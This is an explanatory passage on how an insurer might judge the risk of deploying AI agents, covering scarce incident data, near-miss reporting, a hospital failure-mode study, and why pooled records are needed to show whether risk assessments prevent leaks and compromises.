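Incident data is also scarce, so a figure such as 2% can look more certain than it is. Critics argue that this makes the numbers meaningless, but a decision to deploy depends on a judgement about the risk even if nobody writes it down. A range at least shows which assumptions matter, and the insurer would choose the same first control for almost any plausible chance of a compromise. Companies could improve the figures by sharing reports of near misses. AIUC proposes that they record the cause of each one, how long detection took and which control limited the harm.

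### Evidence that assessments reduce harm

There is very little direct evidence that organisations that assess their agents this way suffer less harm than those that do not. Khoo and colleagues leave testing the risks and controls in their register to future work. Most published evidence on agents concerns single controls, such as masking fields a task does not need.

Older methods have a longer but mixed record. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study in a British hospital, examined a method in which a team lists how each step of a process could fail and scores every failure. Two teams applied it to the use of two antibiotics. They mapped the process accurately, but neither listed missed doses, the most common problem in the hospital's incident reports. The insurer should therefore search its complaints and past incidents before it relies on a meeting of experts.

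An insurer could test its own procedure by introducing it for half of its claims first, but 20 leaks a year are too few for a quick answer. If the procedure halved the leak rate, the insurer would expect about five leaks in that half and ten in the other in the first year, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The transfer tool has a 2% annual risk of compromise, so the insurer would wait 50 years on average to see one. A hundred insurers with separate tools and the same risk would together see about two compromises a year, so only pooled records could show within a reasonable time whether assessments prevent the largest losses.
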